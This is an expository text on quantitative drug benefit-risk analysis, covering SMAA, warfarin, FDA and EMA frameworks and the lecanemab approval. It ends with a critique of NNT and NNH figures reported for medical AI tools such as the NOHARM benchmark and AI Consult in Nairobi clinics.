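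Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) works without exact weights. It draws the weights at random from all those consistent with what is known, usually draws the effects from their distributions as well, and puts both into the additive model. The main result is the share of draws in which each option ranks first.

For the tablet, suppose a committee agrees only that a stroke is at least as bad as a major bleed, and a major bleed at least as bad as persistent nausea. A stroke has a weight of 1, a bleed a weight b between 0 and 1, and nausea a weight s between 0 and b. On a graph with b along one axis and s along the other, the permitted weights form a triangle with an area of 0.5. Using the trial's rates, the tablet wins if:

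20 − 8b − 100s > 0

This holds in a part of the triangle with an area of about 0.141. If the weights are spread evenly over the triangle, the tablet is the better option for 0.141 ÷ 0.5, or about 28%, of the possible weightings, so the ranking alone does not determine which option is better.

The share is low because the ranking allows weights that few people would accept. The average weight for nausea in the triangle is one third, which would make three cases of nausea as bad as a stroke. If the committee also agrees that a stroke is at least as bad as ten cases of nausea, the tablet's benefit outweighs its harms with every permitted set of weights. In the least favourable case, where a bleed is as bad as a stroke and a case of nausea is a tenth as bad, the net benefit is 20 − 8 − 10 = 2.

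A larger trial would help much less than this one extra judgement. The share stays at about 28% when the event rates vary along with the weights, and it would still be about 28% if a trial were large enough to confirm the observed rates exactly.

The 28% is a share of possible opinions, not the chance that the tablet is better than placebo, and it depends on what "spread evenly" means. The usual form of SMAA spreads the swing weights evenly over all combinations that add up to 1. With the ranges from the earlier multi-criteria model and the same ranking of the three events, the tablet then wins in about 58% of draws. The trial results and the committee's opinion are unchanged, but more of the draws now give nausea little weight.

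The choice of ranges can also affect the result. E and colleagues report that in the rimonabant study, the scales for SMAA came from the 95% confidence intervals, whereas stakeholders chose the scales for the ordinary model. Ranges based on confidence intervals shrink as trials get larger, which can alter the share of wins when the weights are unknown. Analysts who report this share should therefore state the ranges and test other ways of distributing the weights.

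### What a ranking can settle

Tervonen, Hillege and colleagues (2010), in *A state-of-the-art multi-criteria model for drug benefit-risk analysis*, used SMAA to compare four antidepressants on one benefit and five side effects. They ran 10,000 draws with no information about preferences, and then used an expert's ranking of the six effects for mild and for severe depression. She ranked effectiveness last for mild depression and first for severe depression, and left the order of the side effects the same. The table gives the share of draws in which each drug came first:

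| Drug | No ranking | Mild depression | Severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| Paroxetine | 25% | 45% | 42% |
| Sertraline | 17% | 4% | 18% |
| Venlafaxine | 39% | 21% | 40% |

The ranking for severe depression practically rules out fluoxetine but leaves paroxetine and venlafaxine nearly tied. A doctor choosing between those two needs to know more than the order of the effects.

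SMAA can also identify the preferences that favour a given drug. A drug's central weight vector is the average of all the sets of weights that rank it first. Venlafaxine's gives little weight to nausea, which affected 31% of patients on venlafaxine and less than 20% on each of the other drugs. A doctor can compare these typical weights with their own preferences without having to state exact numbers.

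A second figure, the confidence factor, is the probability that a drug comes first when the weights are fixed at that drug's central values. It was 0.74 for venlafaxine and 0.48 for fluoxetine, so even for someone whose preferences suit fluoxetine, another drug came first in slightly more than half of the draws. Because the weights are fixed, the remaining uncertainty is about the drugs' effects, and better trials could reduce it.

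### Warfarin

The PROTECT partnership, which studied natalizumab, also applied SMAA to warfarin. Warfarin prevents clots in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, but it also causes bleeding. *Wave 2 Case Study Report* (Hallgreen, van den Ham and colleagues, 2013) combined five older trials that compared warfarin with placebo or no treatment in patients, most of whom had never had a stroke.

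They took most of the weights from a 2012 article by Pink. It had no figure for death, so the team assumed one. The weights below are relative to a death:

| Outcome | Change per 1,000 patients a year (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 14.7 fewer (0.8 to 28.6 fewer) | 1 |
| Disabling stroke from a clot | 12.5 fewer (4.5 to 20.6 fewer) | 0.58 |
| Non-disabling stroke from a clot | 13.0 fewer (6.6 to 19.3 fewer) | 0.35 |
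| Major bleed | 2.9 more (2.4 fewer to 8.2 more) | 0.35 |
| Minor bleed | 45.0 more (28.5 to 61.5 more) | 0.15 |

Multiplying and adding gives a net gain equivalent to preventing about 19 deaths per 1,000 patients a year. Without the row for deaths, the gain would be only about 4. The result therefore relies heavily on deaths, the outcome whose weight the team had to assume and whose interval comes close to zero.

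In the simulation, the probability that warfarin was better than no treatment was nearly 1. The trials had defined major bleeds inconsistently, and some may have left patients disabled. The team therefore tried weighting every major bleed as heavily as a disabling stroke, and the probability was still about 0.99.

The team also ran the model with no weights specified. IMI PROTECT concludes that the result would be overturned only if a minor bleed were worse than a death or a disabling stroke, and a major bleed several times worse. This overstates how extreme the weights must be. With the average differences in the table and the other weights unchanged, warfarin loses its advantage once a minor bleed counts as more than about 0.57 of a death, roughly the weight of a disabling stroke. Hardly anyone would weight a minor bleed that heavily, so the result still favours warfarin.

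The probability of nearly 1 accounts only for chance variation in the trials' counts, not for the possibility that the trials differ from ordinary practice. The average age of patients was 64 to 69 in four of the five trials but 83 in one observational study. Patients taking warfarin also need regular blood tests, and those in trials may be monitored more closely than others. Hallgreen and colleagues found that event rates in ordinary practice mostly resembled those in the trials, but cautioned that the balance might be less favourable for people over 80.

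### A high probability with a bad worst case

The share of draws in which a drug beats placebo doesn't measure the size of the gains or losses. When the tablet does worse than placebo, the average loss is about 5 stroke-equivalents per 1,000 people, and when it does better, the average gain is about 16. A hypothetical second drug might also have a 92% chance of a net gain of 16, but an 8% chance of causing a fatal disease years later, for a total loss of 200. Both drugs would be "92% likely to be beneficial", but the second would have an expected result of 0.92 × 16 − 0.08 × 200 = −1.3, which is a net harm on average.

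The figure of 0.76 for telithromycin has a similar weakness. The calculation counted liver, heart and vision problems and fainting together, so it gave liver failure the same weight as a temporary vision problem. Hallgreen and colleagues list combining benefits and risks into one measure as a challenge for the method.

Defenders can reply that a simulation gives the average net gain, the range of results and the average loss when the drug does worse, as well as a single probability. Analysts can also plot each simulated draw as a dot on a benefit-risk plane, with the extra benefit along one axis and the extra harm along the other. IMI PROTECT recommends this kind of scatter plot for representing uncertainty. On such a plot, the second drug would have a separate cluster of dots far out on the harmful side, which the 92% figure does not show.

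If the weights correctly reflect how bad each event is, the better option under expected utility is the one with the higher average, even if it does worse in most draws, because the average already includes the rare bad results. A regulator may still want to see the worst draws separately, because approving a drug exposes many people to the same unknown risk at once, and it may be possible to limit the harm by monitoring patients or approving the drug for a smaller group first.

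The reply works only for harms in the model. The second drug's fatal disease appears on the plot because someone suspected it and gave it an 8% chance.

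## How the US and European regulators weigh a drug

The FDA and the EMA both set out a drug's benefits and harms in a fixed order, publish the comparison, and leave the decision to the judgement of their staff or committee members. Neither approves a drug based on a total score. Both agencies have tried weighted models and accept them from companies, but neither is bound by the results.

### The FDA's framework

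In 2012, Congress required the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefit and risk, without changing the criteria for approval. The agency's drug centre has included the framework in its review documents since 2015. It is a table with four topics, and for each one reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in another. Suppose that an older drug already lowers the two-year risk of stroke from 6% to 5%. For the invented tablet, a reviewer might then write:

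| Topic | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Without treatment, 6% of these people have a stroke within two years. The trial did not record how severe the strokes were. | Strokes can kill or disable, so preventing them is valuable. |
| Current treatment options | An older drug lowers the risk to 5%. No trial has compared it with the tablet. | Some patients need a more effective drug. |
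| Benefit | 20 fewer strokes per 1,000 people, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 39. | Worthwhile if the trial's estimate is about right. |
| Risk and risk management | 8 more major bleeds per 1,000 people (from 2 fewer to 18 more) and 100 more cases of nausea. The trial could have missed a rare fatal harm. | Doctors can avoid prescribing it to people who bleed easily. Patients who feel sick can stop. |

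The reviewers then write an overall conclusion, in which they might recommend approval for people at high risk of stroke and require a larger study of bleeding once the tablet is on sale.

The first two topics determine how much risk is acceptable. According to its 2023 guidance, the FDA may accept more risk and more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment. It is likely to accept less when safer treatments exist, or when healthy people may take the drug for prevention. In a weighted model, these considerations would affect the choice of comparator and the weights.

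The FDA may approve a drug despite a serious risk if, for example, the drug improves the most important outcome of a life-threatening disease or helps patients who don't respond to existing drugs. It also helps if patients can soon tell whether the drug is working, because those who get no benefit can stop before they run much risk. The tablet lacks this advantage, because a patient will notice the nausea but can't feel whether the tablet is preventing a stroke.

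### When some patients would accept the risk

The FDA judges a drug by its effect on everyone who would receive it, so it may reject one that some patients would choose. The case for rejection is strongest when nobody can identify the few who might benefit most.

Suppose a drug greatly helps 5 of every 100 patients and permanently damages the livers of 10, and doctors can't predict whom it will help or harm. A patient who is willing to take the risk has the same poor odds as everyone else. If a blood test could identify a group in which 40 of every 100 benefit, the FDA could approve the drug for that group alone.

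This argument is weaker when patients differ in what they value rather than in how they respond, as in the earlier examples of nausea and obesity devices. In its drug guidance, the agency recommends preference studies when patients' views vary considerably, but it treats the results as one factor in judging the drug for the whole population. Preference results can't make up for a lack of evidence that the drug works.

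### Numerical analysis and the company's application

The FDA says benefit-risk assessment "inevitably" involves "a qualitative, subjective judgment", and considers a descriptive approach adequate in many cases. It suggests further analysis may be useful when the trade-offs are complex or the uncertainty is unusually large. For example, a company might estimate a long-term benefit from a short trial, or combine benefits and harms using weights from a preference study.

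The FDA doesn't prescribe a method. It advises companies to discuss their plans early and to specify the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose weights that suit the results. Even a well-planned analysis doesn't determine the decision, though it may inform it, and the FDA considers such results typically not useful on their own.

The agency has used numerical models before. Angelis and Phillips mention that its biologics centre used one to analyse a home HIV test, and its device centre used one to analyse removable filters that catch blood clots.

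American rules require every company to explain in its application why the drug's benefits exceed its risks. The layout of that explanation comes from M4E(R2), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) on the clinical part of a common application format. ICH revised the guideline in 2016, and the FDA adopted it in 2017. In section 2.5.6, which covers conclusions about benefit and risk, companies describe the disease and current treatments, then the key benefits, the key risks and the balance between them, much as FDA reviewers do.

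The FDA separately asks companies to report both the relative and the absolute effect for events that either happen or don't, which prevents the mismatched reporting described earlier. It also suggests showing the main benefits and harms side by side in an effects table or forest plot. If several rows measure the same benefit, the company should say so, so that readers don't count it more than once.

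### The European assessment report

European assessment reports follow a similar order but keep uncertainty separate. In the EMA interviews where assessors gave different definitions of a benefit, many also confused the size of an effect with the uncertainty about it. Since 2009, the EMA has therefore divided the evidence into favourable effects, unfavourable effects, and the uncertainties about each.

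An effects table follows, which the EMA has required since 2015 for new active substances and for important extensions of a drug's use. The assessors then discuss how important the effects are and state whether the benefit-risk balance is positive. Unlike the version in the EMA project team's instructions, the table in the lecanemab report has no column for the range of each effect, so anyone applying swing weights would have to add the ranges first.

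The EMA's committee for human medicines votes on a recommendation, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. Members who disagree with the majority can publish their reasons, as they did at length for lecanemab.

### Lecanemab: half a point on an 18-point scale

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, given by infusion every two weeks. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. The main trial compared it with placebo in 1,795 people over 18 months. The main outcome was the change in CDR-SB, a dementia score that runs from 0 to 18 and rises as memory and daily functioning get worse.

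In its questions and answers on lecanemab, EMA (2024) reports that the average score rose by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo. Patients on the drug therefore declined 0.45 points (27%) less.

The main harm is amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are changes visible on brain scans. These can be fluid buildup in the brain (ARIA-E) or small bleeds (ARIA-H). In the full trial, 12.6% of patients on lecanemab had ARIA-E and 16.9% had ARIA-H. Most had no symptoms, but some cases were serious.

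In July 2024, the committee recommended refusing lecanemab because it judged the benefit too small to outweigh these risks. Alzheimer Europe (2024), a patients' organisation, objected that eight other regulators had already approved the drug and warned that wealthier patients might seek treatment abroad while others went without. The eight approvals are weak evidence that the committee was wrong, because those regulators relied largely on the same trial. Unequal access is a real drawback of refusal, but it doesn't affect whether the drug does patients more good than harm.

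### The reversal

The company, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding the patients at greatest risk. These were people with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that makes both Alzheimer's disease and ARIA more likely. Excluding them removed 274 of the trial's participants, 141 of whom had taken lecanemab. Based on the published percentages, about 46 of those 141, or one in three, had brain swelling.

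The results for the remaining 1,521 people were:

| Outcome over 18 months | Lecanemab | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worsening in CDR-SB | 1.22 points | 1.75 points | 0.53 points less |
| Brain swelling on a scan | 8.9% | 1.3% | 7.6 more per 100 |
| Brain swelling with symptoms | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6 more per 100 |
| Small bleeds on a scan | 12.9% | 6.8% | 6.1 more per 100 |
| Bleed larger than 1 cm | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3 more per 100 |

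The NNH is therefore about 13 for any swelling and 63 for swelling with symptoms. For large bleeds it is about 375, but that figure is based on four cases against two, so chance could easily explain the difference. The benefit has no corresponding NNT because the trial measured an average change in a score, not whether an event happened.

In November 2024, the committee reversed its opinion and recommended lecanemab for people with one or no copies of ApoE4. According to EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024), the majority considered that this restriction made severe and symptomatic ARIA acceptably rare. The majority also relied on a model's estimate that patients on placebo reached the treated group's 18-month level of decline about six months earlier, and on analyses suggesting a 34% lower risk of progressing to the next stage of the disease. The committee's discussion doesn't give absolute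 rates alongside the 34%, so readers can't calculate from it how many patients avoid progression.

The report also states that decline was 33.5% slower in the restricted group, but the averages in the table above give 30%. The 33.5% figure matches a second pair of averages in the report's effects table, 1.151 and 1.730. Those averages differ by 0.579, but the difference printed beside them is 0.535.

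The approval came with conditions. Patients need a brain scan before treatment and again before the 5th, 7th and 14th infusions, and people taking anticoagulants must not start the drug. Doctors have to enrol every patient in a controlled access programme, and the company has to study side effects and disease progression in all its European patients.

### Sixteen members disagree

Sixteen committee members signed a dissent. They argued that the benefit in the restricted group was still small and came from a single main trial, and that the EMA's advisory group of clinical experts and patient representatives had not considered it clinically relevant. Their main concern was that three patients had died with ARIA or a large brain bleed during the trial's extension, in which everyone received the drug. Two had two copies of ApoE4, but the third had none, so the restriction would not have excluded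 that patient.

A weaker argument of theirs is that patients on lecanemab and on placebo both declined by more than the smallest clinically important amount. This shows that lecanemab is not a cure, but nobody had claimed that it was, and a drug that slows a progressive disease without stopping it will always produce this result if the trial lasts long enough.

The official effects table has no row for the deaths or for brain swelling without symptoms, so someone who reads only the table sees a swelling rate of 1.6% instead of 8.9%. The committee also left repeated scans and genetic testing out of the balance because it considered them features of the treatment, not harms. A patient who dreads scanners, or whose children would rather not learn about their inherited risk, might count them as harms.

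A rough calculation shows how both sides could accept the same data. Per 1,000 people treated for 18 months, lecanemab prevents a total of 530 points of decline. With a linear value function, that equals sparing 29 people the full decline from 0 to 18 on the scale. If a death counts as 180 points, ten times the length of the scale, about three deaths per 1,000 people would cancel the benefit.

No patient on lecanemab died of ARIA or a large bleed during the 18-month randomised trial. But with 757 people from the restricted group on the drug, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about four deaths per 1,000, so the trial alone can't rule out a death rate that would reverse the verdict.

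The straight line may also be wrong. If nearly everyone gains about half a point, and patients and their families can't notice a change that small, the 530 points may be worth very little. They may be worth a great deal if a few people gain several points and many gain nothing. The members seem to have disagreed at least as much about the value of the benefit as about the seriousness of the harm, and neither disagreement can be resolved from the effects table.

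### The American decision and later changes

Well before the European refusal, the FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, on evidence that the drug removes amyloid, and full approval that July, after the results of the main trial. By November 2024, regulators in Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Great Britain had also approved it, according to Patient Care Online (2024).

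The American label carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning, about ARIA, and advises genetic testing before treatment, but it doesn't exclude people with two copies of ApoE4. The FDA leaves the decision to these patients and their doctors. The EMA's committee excluded them, so after the European reversal the two agencies agreed about most patients and differed mainly over this group.

The European position is easy to defend if the drug does not work in people with two copies. Placebo would then offer at least as much benefit with less harm, and no reasonable weights could justify treatment. The trial found an apparent lack of benefit in this group, but the group was small and the EMA found no plausible biological explanation, so the result may be due to chance. A regulator who takes that view has more reason to let patients decide.

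Before acting on the recommendation, the European Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information and to check that the wording of the safety measures was clear. In February 2025 the committee replied that its opinion needed no change, and the Commission authorised the drug that April. Each member state then had to decide separately whether its health system would pay for the drug, as EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* explains. In August 2025, the FDA recommended an additional scan before the third infusion, to catch ARIA earlier.

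### What happened when regulators tried formal models

The EMA's project on benefit-risk methods included field tests of MCDA at the French, British, Dutch, German and Spanish drug agencies between October 2010 and February 2011. Each agency chose a drug it was then assessing. Four to six people who knew the drug well, including clinical assessors, spent a day building a model with a facilitator. The tests ran alongside the real assessments and did not affect them.

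Participants rated their agency's existing methods on 20 questions before the workshop, and rated the modelling session on the same questions afterwards. The EMA project team reports that the average rating rose on all 20 questions, with a mean rise of 1.12 points on a seven-point scale. The largest rise, 2.95 points, was for how easily participants could test how different perspectives affected the result.

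The team called this "ample evidence" of success, which is too strong. Only 19 people completed both questionnaires, the agencies had chosen the drugs partly because they seemed suitable for modelling, and the team was evaluating its own workshops. The ratings show that assessors liked the method, but not that it led them to better decisions.

The participants also had to search hard for basic information. None of the assessment reports contained a table summarising the effects of each option. Definitions were scattered or missing, and the groups sometimes had to look up the meaning of a trial's main outcome on the web. The effects table that the EMA now requires fills this gap, and readers can use it without assigning weights.

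Because the real drugs in the workshops were confidential, the team illustrated the method with a hypothetical drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In that example, the assessors gave equal weight to having all patients rather than none improve by at least 70% and to lowering the death rate from 3% to zero. With straight-line value functions, one death then counts as much as 33 patients improving by that much. The model also gave those patients credit for improving by 20% and by 50%, which lowers the figure to about 16.

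The assessors had found the comparison difficult, and they might well have rejected "one death for 16 good responses" if someone had put it to them in those words. This can count for the method, because the model exposed an implausible judgement that might otherwise have stayed hidden, or against it, because only a reader who did the division would notice.

Angelis and Phillips present the belimumab model described earlier as the first reported case in which a quantitative model resolved a disagreement among drug regulators. Once the assessors saw that the higher dose came out clearly ahead when the model left out the unobserved harms, they agreed that its benefits were sufficient. The EMA's committee recommended belimumab three months later.

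The committee had not seen the model, however, so the case shows an effect on the assessors but not on the final vote. Phillips also facilitated the session that he and Angelis describe. One of the five field tests involved the same step and had the same result. It was probably the same session, so the two accounts should not count as separate successes.

In a later simulation, three groups used either BRAT or MCDA to decide whether to approve a hypothetical triptan, a type of migraine drug, for people at risk of heart disease. They received background information and data, and had to defend their decision. All three groups found a structured approach valuable and thought that charts that changed as they worked made the issues clearer. The organisers thought the most important lesson was to involve patients early. They had asked for feedback instead of testing the decisions because there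 was no correct answer to test them against, a problem that affects every study of these methods.

### Why regulators still rely on judgement

IMI PROTECT found that numerical indices, which include the NNT and NNH, were generally inadequate for assessing benefit and risk, even though clinicians often use them. The realistic choice is therefore between structured judgement alone and structured judgement with a weighted model.

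Some of the reasons for relying on judgement alone are practical. A model takes at least a day of several experts' time, and many decisions don't need one. Important questions may also be hard to score, such as whether busy hospitals will carry out every scan that lecanemab requires. If two members approve the same drug for different reasons, making them agree on exact weights could prolong a dispute that doesn't affect the decision.

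Angelis and Phillips accept that a qualitative approach may be enough when a drug has one or two benefits and only minor harms. They recommend a full model when there are many effects or when assessors disagree about the trade-offs. They expect that regulators will learn to check these models, as regulators once learned to check companies' statistics.

Their stronger argument is about accountability. The EMA accepts quantitative models but doesn't require them, its committee meets in private, and its published reports don't show how members combined the effects. Angelis and Phillips suspect that disclosing value judgements is "a very sensitive issue". An agency that published its weights would have to explain why it treated a death as equal to 16 good responses for one drug and 100 for another. Patients and companies have a reasonable interest in that explanation, even if giving it would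 be uncomfortable for the agency.

The European committee refused lecanemab in July 2024 and reversed its decision in November. Between the two decisions, the estimated benefit rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.53 points. The rate of brain swelling on the drug fell by about 30% and the rate of small bleeds by about a quarter, and the company offered more safeguards. The published reasons mention all of these changes, but nobody outside the committee can tell which was decisive, or whether the July refusal was a close decision. If the committee had recorded even a rough range of weights in July, it could have shown in November whether the new figures alone were enough to change the result.

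The 2025 ICH draft and the 2026 FDA device guidance on preference studies, described earlier, may make such weights easier to obtain. Neither requires regulators to include patients' preferences in a model or publish their own weights.

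## Numbers needed to treat and to harm calculated for medical AI

Researchers have begun to calculate NNTs and NNHs for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when doctors use them for medical advice. One project tested how often the advice could seriously harm a patient, and two studies in Kenya compared clinicians who had an AI tool with colleagues who did not. Some of the published numbers do not measure what a drug's NNT or NNH measures, although they look similar.

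### NOHARM: a test on 100 consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 real electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors sent specialists written questions about patients. The cases cover ten specialties, and the team altered identifying details. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. In the better of two sample answers, the model GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. In the weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose slowly, with other drugs to prevent a second reaction.

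For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 in total. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9, according to whether its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms:

- **7 to 9:** the doctor should take this action, so leaving it out is an error of omission.
- **4 to 6:** the balance is uncertain, so neither choice counts as a harmful error.
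- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not take this action, so recommending it is an error of commission.

The further a rating is from the midpoint, the more severe the error. A rating of 3 or 7 makes the error mild, 2 or 8 moderate, and 1 or 9 severe. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

Another language model compares each answer with the list. Its scores matched physicians' scores about as closely as physicians' scores matched one another, but it often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. The test therefore measures what could go wrong if a doctor treated the answer as complete and followed it exactly. No patient received the advice, and Wu and colleagues caution that their figures are not rates of harm in real practice.

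### An NNH with nothing subtracted

In the December 2025 version of the study, the worst model had an NNH of 4.5 and the best had 11.5. Recommending nothing in every case had an NNH of 3.5. Wu and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing 1 by the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error. An ordinary NNH is 1 divided by the difference between two rates, but this calculation has no comparator.

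The same method would give absurd results for the invented tablet. Of the 1,000 people who took it, 40 had a stroke, so its "NNH" for stroke would be 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, even though it prevents strokes. Placebo would have an "NNH" of 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 17, although it does nothing. Much of the harm in NOHARM is likewise harm that the model failed to prevent but did not cause. More than 80% of the severe errors in the newest version are omissions, such as failing to mention an urgent test for a disease the patient already has.

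Subtracting the rate for recommending nothing turns every model's NNH into an NNT:

| Version and answer | Cases with a potentially severe error | 1 ÷ rate | Cases needed to avoid one, compared with recommending nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, nothing | 28.6% | 3.5 | – |
| December 2025, worst model | 22.2% | 4.5 | 16 |
| December 2025, best model | 8.7% | 11.5 | 5 |
| 2026, nothing | 37% | 2.7 | – |
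| 2026, worst system | 24.6% | 4.1 | 8 |
| 2026, best system | 2.9% | 34 | 3 |

For the best model of December 2025, the number needed to treat is 1 ÷ (0.286 − 0.087), or about 5. A doctor who followed its advice in five cases, instead of doing nothing, would avoid one case with a potentially severe error. With the worst model, it would take about 16 cases.

The published NNHs are correct if the model is compared with an adviser who never makes a severe error, because the rate to subtract is then zero. A doctor deciding how carefully to check a model's advice may want that figure. But a reader who knows the term from drug trials will take an NNH of 4.5 to mean that the model harms one extra patient in every four or five, even though the model did better than no advice.

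Comparing the model with no recommendation at all favours the model, though, because a patient whose doctor has no AI tool still gets that doctor's own judgement, and often a specialist's reply later. The relevant NNT for a clinic would compare doctors who use the model with doctors who don't.

The two versions are also hard to compare. The error rate for recommending nothing rose from about 29% to 37%, even though that answer is the same in both versions, so the cases or the scoring must have changed. The 2026 version adds 1,000 variants of the original cases, with details altered in ways that should not affect the advice. It also tests newer models and four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before answering. Those tools had the lowest error rates.

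### Forty errors in 22 cases

In the December 2025 results, the worst models made about 40 potentially severe errors per 100 cases, compared with 29 for recommending nothing. They were therefore worse than no advice by number of errors, although every model had fewer cases with at least one such error than no advice did.

Both results can be true because each case counts only once, however many errors it contains. Recommending nothing led to about 29 errors in 29 cases, or one per case. No model had severe errors in more than about 22 cases per 100, so a model with 40 errors averaged nearly two in each affected case.

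Recommending nothing can produce only errors of omission, and no model can omit more than that. If both were scored the same way, at least 11 of the 40 errors must have been harmful recommendations. The worst models therefore helped in some cases where inaction would have been dangerous, and made several serious mistakes in others. Counting cases is reasonable if one severe error is enough to ruin the outcome, but it understates the harm if each error adds its own.

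### A trial with 101 physicians

The 2026 version includes a randomised trial in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the cases. They wrote two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Wu and colleagues scored the plans the same way as the models' answers, using a measure that combines how many of the recommended actions were appropriate with how many of the appropriate actions the plan included.

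Physicians scored higher on average when they could use AI, but lower than leading models did alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and many left out appropriate recommendations it gave them. Wu and colleagues calculate that the physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant, if they had added all its recommendations to their plans.

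However, the scoring may favour the models. Eight language models generated the original list of possible actions, which physicians then condensed and checked. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may not think to write down. A plan that lists everything scores well on this test but might be too long to carry out.

The score also depends on weights. A moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the models' ranking was stable at nearby values. They did not ask patients or doctors whether one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones, so the weights are not preferences like those researchers collect for drugs.

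This trial has the comparator that the NNHs lack, but its main outcome is a difference in average scores. Such a difference has no corresponding NNT, as with lecanemab's effect on the dementia scale.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had built the tool, AI Consult, into its electronic medical records using OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI Consult checks the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

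Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits. (Its two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to only 39,579. The larger total probably comes from swapping two digits, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859.) A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below follow from the published relative reductions and NNTs:

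| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 27.8% | 19.0% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 34.9% | 31.3% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 34.5% | 29.0% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 56.6% | 49.4% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These are proper NNTs because they have a comparator. For every 14 visits in which the clinician had AI Consult, one fewer had a treatment error. If we treat the error rate without the tool as exact, the confidence interval for the relative reduction gives a wide range for each NNT, about 10 to 26 for treatment errors and about 12 to 42 for diagnostic errors.

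An error here means a physician gave the record one of the two lowest scores on a five-point scale. Raters' agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it can't easily explain the tool's success. A bias in the tool's favour is more worrying, because the raters saw only the notes and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may have been in documentation rather than care.

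The NNT also leaves out clinicians' time. The median visit took 16.4 minutes of the clinician's time with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If the mean times also differed by 3.4 minutes, avoiding one treatment error took about 47 extra minutes (3.4 × 13.9), which matters in a crowded clinic. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Fewer errors did not clearly lead to better recovery. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps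 because they had wanted the medicines.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failure.

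Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These unadjusted rates give an NNH of about 650, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, an NNT of 200.

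Both figures are uncertain. The interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more. In Altman's notation, the estimate and its interval are NNTB 200 (NNTB 77 to ∞ to NNTH 1,000). The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure, though the tool may have a modest benefit.

In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same for an appropriate treatment plan. The trial, which had different funding, from the Gates Foundation, therefore supported the first study's finding on clinical decisions, but the benefit to patients remained unproven.

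### From an avoided error to a healthier patient

A clinical error is an intermediate outcome that may or may not lead to harm. The tool had an NNT of 14 for treatment errors, but it can't have helped as many as one patient in 14, because most of the errors evidently did not lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Without the tool, more than half of visits had a treatment error, yet treatment failed in only 2% of patients in the later trial.

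The two studies together allow a rough forecast. Suppose that every treatment failure results from a treatment error, and that the errors AI Consult prevents are as dangerous as the rest. Cutting errors by 12.7% would then cut failures by 12.7%:

- Failures avoided = 2.02% × 12.7% = 0.257 percentage points, or about 2.6 per 1,000 patients.
- NNT for treatment failure = 1 ÷ 0.00257, or about 390.

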